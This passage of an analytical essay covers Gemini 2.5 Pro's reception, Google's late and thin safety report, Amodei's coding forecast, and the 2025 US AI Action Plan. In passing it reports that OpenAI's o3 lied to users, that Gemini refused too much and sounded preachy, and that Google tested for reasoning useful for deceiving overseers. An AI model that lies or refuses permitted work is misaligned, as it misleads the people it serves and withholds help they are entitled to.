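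Reports like these can show that a model is able to do something, but not how often, because most people tried a task once and had no reason to write about an unremarkable result. Comparisons with older models are even less reliable. One reader who praised Gemini for solving an algebra problem noticed that Claude 3.7 now solved it too, though he was fairly sure it had failed when it came out. Either the model had changed or one of its two answers was luck, and a single trial can't tell those apart. Mowshowitz noted a bias against Gemini, since many readers had given personal instructions to Claude and ChatGPT but not yet to Gemini. The agreement among so many different users is still some evidence, particularly since it matched the benchmarks.

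By early May he had changed his ranking. He thought OpenAI's newer o3 was more directly useful more often, though he trusted Gemini more because o3 lied. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, as the best result for a model without tools. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model had tools, which explains part of the difference.

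### The missing system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, as it had done with Gemini 2.0. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, called this a bad norm for the future but said it "isn't concerning now". Thomas Woodside, who also works on AI policy, disagreed. He said Anthropic had found that its model improved people's performance on biological tests by a factor of 2.1, and that it considered anything under 2.8 an acceptable risk. If Google used a similar limit, its stronger model might already have passed it, and nobody outside the company could know. Mowshowitz sided with Woodside, writing, "I don't know if it's a problem now, and that's the problem."

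Shakeel Hashim thought Google had broken its promises. In his newsletter, Transformer, he called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement didn't include the word "safety". In July 2023 Google had promised the Biden White House a report on every significant model more powerful than the existing frontier, including the results of safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had promised to report its models' capabilities and limits and to be open about how it assessed their risks. Hashim argued more broadly that if companies regulate themselves, publication is the only way to check that they are doing it.

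Google told Nolan and Kahn (*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested the model. The passages that critics quoted from the two pledges set no deadline, so Google could say that its report was late but that it had broken neither pledge. That defense is weak, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people have the product. It also doesn't address the Seoul promise to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing risks.

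Google published the model card on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model. The seven-page card listed tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. It reported other safety figures only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as a drop of 3.6 percentage points in text violations. Without the starting level, readers couldn't tell whether violations were now rare or still common. Google conceded that the model refused too much and could sound "preachy", which was Mowshowitz's complaint. An AI governance expert told Kahn and Nolan (2025) that the document was "meager" and "worrisome", and *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported similar criticism.

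Mowshowitz's explanation was "operational incompetence" rather than malice, since Google was bad at telling people about its products in general. People who opened the Gemini app without a subscription, for example, got no hint that a new model had arrived. But Google wrote in the card that it publishes a technical report once per model family, after general release, and reports on dangerous capabilities on a separate schedule. Google may not have wanted to hide anything, but incompetence alone does not explain a deliberate policy of reporting later.

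Google addressed Woodside's question in the fuller technical report, which it posted to a public research archive in July 2025. It concluded that the model had not reached its critical threshold for help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, Google reached the same conclusion about cyberattacks, autonomy and the kind of reasoning a model would need to deceive its overseers. In cybersecurity, however, the model had passed an early-warning level that Google sets below the threshold, which gave some support to Woodside's worry. Wildeford was right that the model was not yet dangerous by Google's standards, but he could not have known it in March.

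The dispute continued into the summer. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI, which said the release "sets a dangerous precedent". TIME reported that Google had by then mentioned outside testers and had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the public release. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argued that the company had broken its promises to governments and the public. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments.

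Google has since published model cards more promptly. Willison found one among the documents released with Gemini 3 Pro on its launch day in November 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for many models into August 2026. The worst of the March complaint no longer applies, though a card published on time can still lack detail.

### Two forecasts

Disappointing releases from xAI and OpenAI, and the expense of running o3, had made Mowshowitz think it more plausible that AI progress was stalling. Gemini 2.5 persuaded him that models would keep improving and that Google could compete at the top. One good model is modest evidence for a trend, and he presented this as an adjustment to his expectations, not as proof. Later scores on Humanity's Last Exam show that he was right about continued improvement, even after some allowance for the use of tools.

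He was more cautious about a forecast from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months and almost all of it within twelve. Mowshowitz expected rapid change but said he would bet against the forecast. He thought Amodei probably believed it, because he could not see what Anthropic would gain from exaggerating.

About six months later, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When his interviewer pressed him, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. The original prediction had no such limits, so on its ordinary meaning Mowshowitz won the first half of the bet. He won mostly because of timing, since by December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The share of code is also a weaker measure than it sounds, because a programmer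 who accepts an AI's suggestion for every routine line can reach a high percentage while still doing most of the difficult work.

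## July 2025 onward: the Action Plan compared with the March requests

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, a day after the deadline in Trump's January order. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an overview by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists three authors for the plan: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The plan opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

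The recommendations that follow are drier, and most assign a task to a federal agency. They fall under three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, research, and the use of AI in government and business. The second, on infrastructure, covers data centers, chip factories, electricity and cybersecurity. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exports to allies, export controls against rivals, tests of frontier models, and protection against biological weapons. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte described the goals as nonbinding in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). Many of them would need money from Congress or new rules to take effect.

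Trump also signed three executive orders that day, which appear on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page. One speeds up federal permits for data centers. Another has the Commerce Department collect proposals for export packages that combine American chips, models and related services. The third, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

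| Subject | Requests in March | The plan in July | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | OpenAI and Google: preemption for frontier models | Less AI funding for states with "burdensome" rules | Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws (October 2026) |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google: freedom to train on protected work | Nothing | Anthropic settles with authors for $1.5 billion (September 2025) |
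| Chip export controls | Anthropic and the Institute for Progress: control the H20. Google: lighter rules for cloud companies | Better enforcement, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines | Licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies (November 2026) |
| Open models | Institute for Progress: prizes and computing power for American ones | More computing power for researchers, help for small businesses | The leading open model is Chinese (December 2026) |
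| Energy and permitting | All four: faster permits | Faster permits, federal land, a stronger grid | Largest AI data center has about 0.95 gigawatts (September 2026) |
| Government testing | Anthropic: keep AISI and build national security tests. Others: similar, mostly voluntary | Tests in partnership with developers | Anthropic's draft bill would let a court block a dangerous model (October 2026) |
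| Security and interpretability | Anthropic: protect AI companies from theft. Institute for Progress: large research programs | A research program, and security work with developers | Kratsios says research needs continued funding from Congress (summer 2025) |

The Action Plan overlaps heavily with the March requests, but this does not show who influenced whom. For example, OpenAI and the Institute for Progress had both asked the government to look for backdoors in foreign models, and the White House gave that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for AISI. Either submission could have prompted this, or neither. Anthropic's claim that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission has the same weakness, since almost everyone had asked for faster permits.

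Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the plan read "like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms". The institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM* includes her comment, along with Lehane's approval of the plan for OpenAI. She had good reason to say this, because the White House offered the companies faster construction and a large new customer in the federal government while placing almost no obligations on them in return. The White House press release *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) lists endorsements from the chip designer Arm and the chief executive of the software company Box, among others. But OpenAI did not get its two most contentious requests, legal preemption and a statement on copyright, and the plan included tighter export enforcement, which chip sellers had little reason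 to want.

### State laws, copyright and chips

Preempting state AI laws required an act of Congress. Earlier that summer, the Senate had defeated a ten-year moratorium on such laws, according to *White House unveils AI Action Plan* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The White House instead told agencies that fund AI projects to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where the state's rules might make that funding less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

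The clause's effect depends largely on what counts as "burdensome", a word the White House did not define, as the trade publication CFO Dive pointed out. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told CFO Dive that the clause was "a significant threat" because it might affect so many kinds of funding. The White House also asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Bullock, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, doubted that the commission's powers could support broad preemption of those laws.

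At the launch, Trump criticized state AI laws more bluntly than the plan did, telling the industry that "you can't have one state holding you up". In December 2025 he signed another executive order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some of the states' broadband money at risk. Companies were still looking to Congress for a lasting solution in October 2026, when Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the bill would override some state laws and that Anthropic had promised to rewrite that part. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

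The White House made no recommendation on copyright. The word does not appear in the recommendations reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump said at the launch that copyright should not apply to AI training, and Mowshowitz overstated the position when he commented that this "is indeed current American law". Two federal trial judges in California had ruled for AI companies in June, but trial rulings do not bind other courts, and the judges disagreed about the reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of them held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed in September to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle that case. Kratsios called the subject "quite controversial" and said Congress might need to address it.

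The Action Plan's recommendations on chips were stricter than what the administration was doing. The White House proposed using location features on advanced chips to check that they had not reached hostile countries, and wanted new controls on the components of chipmaking machines. The plan did not mention the H20, a chip the administration had decided to let Nvidia sell to China. In *The Week in AI Governance*, a roundup from the following week, Mowshowitz passed on a report that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s. By then Kratsios had said he worried less about smuggling than about Chinese front companies using legally exported chips. Mowshowitz thought this ignored overwhelming evidence of smuggling.

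In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. But since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have required a license if they go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Congress was considering stricter controls in early December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

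Two of the plan's larger ambitions were still some way off in late 2026. The White House wanted the leading open models to be American, but Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led one independent ranking on 3 December 2026. On energy, Anthropic had expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) put the largest operating site at 946 megawatts, less than a fifth of that, although a company can train one model across several sites.

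### "Pretty good"

Mowshowitz had expected the plan to do harm. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he concluded that it would help, though not enough. He liked the third pillar most. He called the testing of frontier models for national security risks "excellent", even though it left out the dangers he considered most important. The chip enforcement pleasantly surprised him, since the administration was selling H20 chips to China. He also liked a proposal to require laboratories with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This is one of the firmest items in the plan because the White House wanted to enforce the rule rather than rely on promises.

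The research program on interpretability, control and robustness also surprised Mowshowitz. The White House justified it by saying that the military cannot rely on systems whose behavior nobody can predict. The Institute for Progress had made much the same argument in March, and Mowshowitz complained then that it ignored existential risk. He was now content to see the work funded for whatever reason.

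Most of his objections were that the Action Plan was too weak or left something out. He asked how the government would ensure it tested models before their release, and what it would do if it found a problem. He called the absence of solar and wind power "glaring" and said the same about skilled immigration, but he did not blame its drafters, who had no power over either policy. He also noted that the plan never mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

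Mowshowitz worried about how officials might interpret two passages. One was the demand that the government buy only from developers whose models were free of "top-down ideological bias". The executive order reassured him because it covered only federal purchases and let a company comply by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives its model. The other was the clause on state funding. He would not have minded if it targeted laws on algorithmic discrimination or obstacles to building data centers. But if officials considered a law "burdensome" for imposing any cost at all, the clause could threaten New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and he took Trump's remarks at the launch as a sign that it might.

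Mowshowitz tried to ignore the Action Plan's rhetoric wherever it did not affect a proposal, because he thought the sensible precautions were much the same whether AI had a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of turning out well. If officials had to sound certain of success to take those precautions, he was willing to let them "talk a different talk". He believed the plan's drafters were preparing for the risks of very advanced AI as well as they could without being able to say so.

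### The argument in the comments

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the plan was close to the worst piece of policy work he had seen. He saw it as a call to mobilize the whole economy for a race that could kill everyone, and thought the competent drafting made it worse. He compared the situation to a government announcing that it would triple its nuclear arsenal, while people who had spent their careers trying to prevent nuclear war praised a line about iodine supplements.

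He also disputed the proposals themselves. He judged about half of the plan's 30 headings bad, and he thought the push to make more chips in America was among the worst. Advanced chips come from very few places, and he saw this bottleneck as the best hope for any future agreement to slow AI down. Mowshowitz wished the White House had spent more on chip factories. Their disagreement was therefore partly about what good policy would be, and more attention to rhetoric would not have settled it.

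Habryka's best argument was that the recommendations were vague and had little legal force, so officials would interpret them according to the rhetoric. They could easily drop an item that conflicted with the idea of a race and add new ones that suited it.

Mowshowitz first replied that the rhetoric was terrible but less so than he had expected, and that it left the prospects for international treaties no worse than before. After the two men talked, he conceded that he should have emphasized more how bad he thought the rhetoric and the administration's overall course were. Another commenter told him not to bother, because plenty of people were already arguing about Trump and Mowshowitz was more useful when he explained what agencies had to do and who had good ideas for doing it. The commenter added that taking sides would only "contaminate" his message.

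He did not take that advice. In *The Week in AI Governance*, he wrote that the rhetoric might have more effect than the proposals, and that officials might treat praise for the proposals as approval of the whole approach. He also reversed his position on treaties, now saying that the proposals did not make international cooperation harder but that the rhetoric was "a completely different story". He still thought the proposals were as good as anyone could reasonably have hoped.

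Mowshowitz's July response to the Action Plan is hard to reconcile with his treatment of OpenAI in March. He had rejected the excuse that the company was only being strategic, writing, "When people tell you who they are, you should believe them." In July he accepted a similar excuse for the plan.

There are some good reasons for the difference. Nobody has to do what a submission recommends, so readers mainly learn from it what the sender wants and how the sender is willing to argue. A plan directs agencies to act, and a laboratory that has to screen its DNA orders will do so regardless of the introduction's language about a race. The administration's views were also well known by July, so Mowshowitz learned little from hearing them again, whereas OpenAI had gone further than other companies writing to the same officials. He also distinguished the people who drafted the plan from those, such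 as Sacks, who could veto it. That distinction is less clear than he suggested, because Sacks was one of the plan's three official authors.

But Habryka was right that a nonbinding plan full of undefined words can't be neatly separated from its tone. Mowshowitz had used Trump's speech to interpret the clause on state laws, and the order of December 2025 showed that he was right to do so. He could also have read the introduction as evidence of how the White House would use its discretion, and still have graded the proposals one by one. The chip policy shows the risk of relying on the proposals alone, since the administration approved sales of a stronger chip to China less than five months after promising better enforcement.
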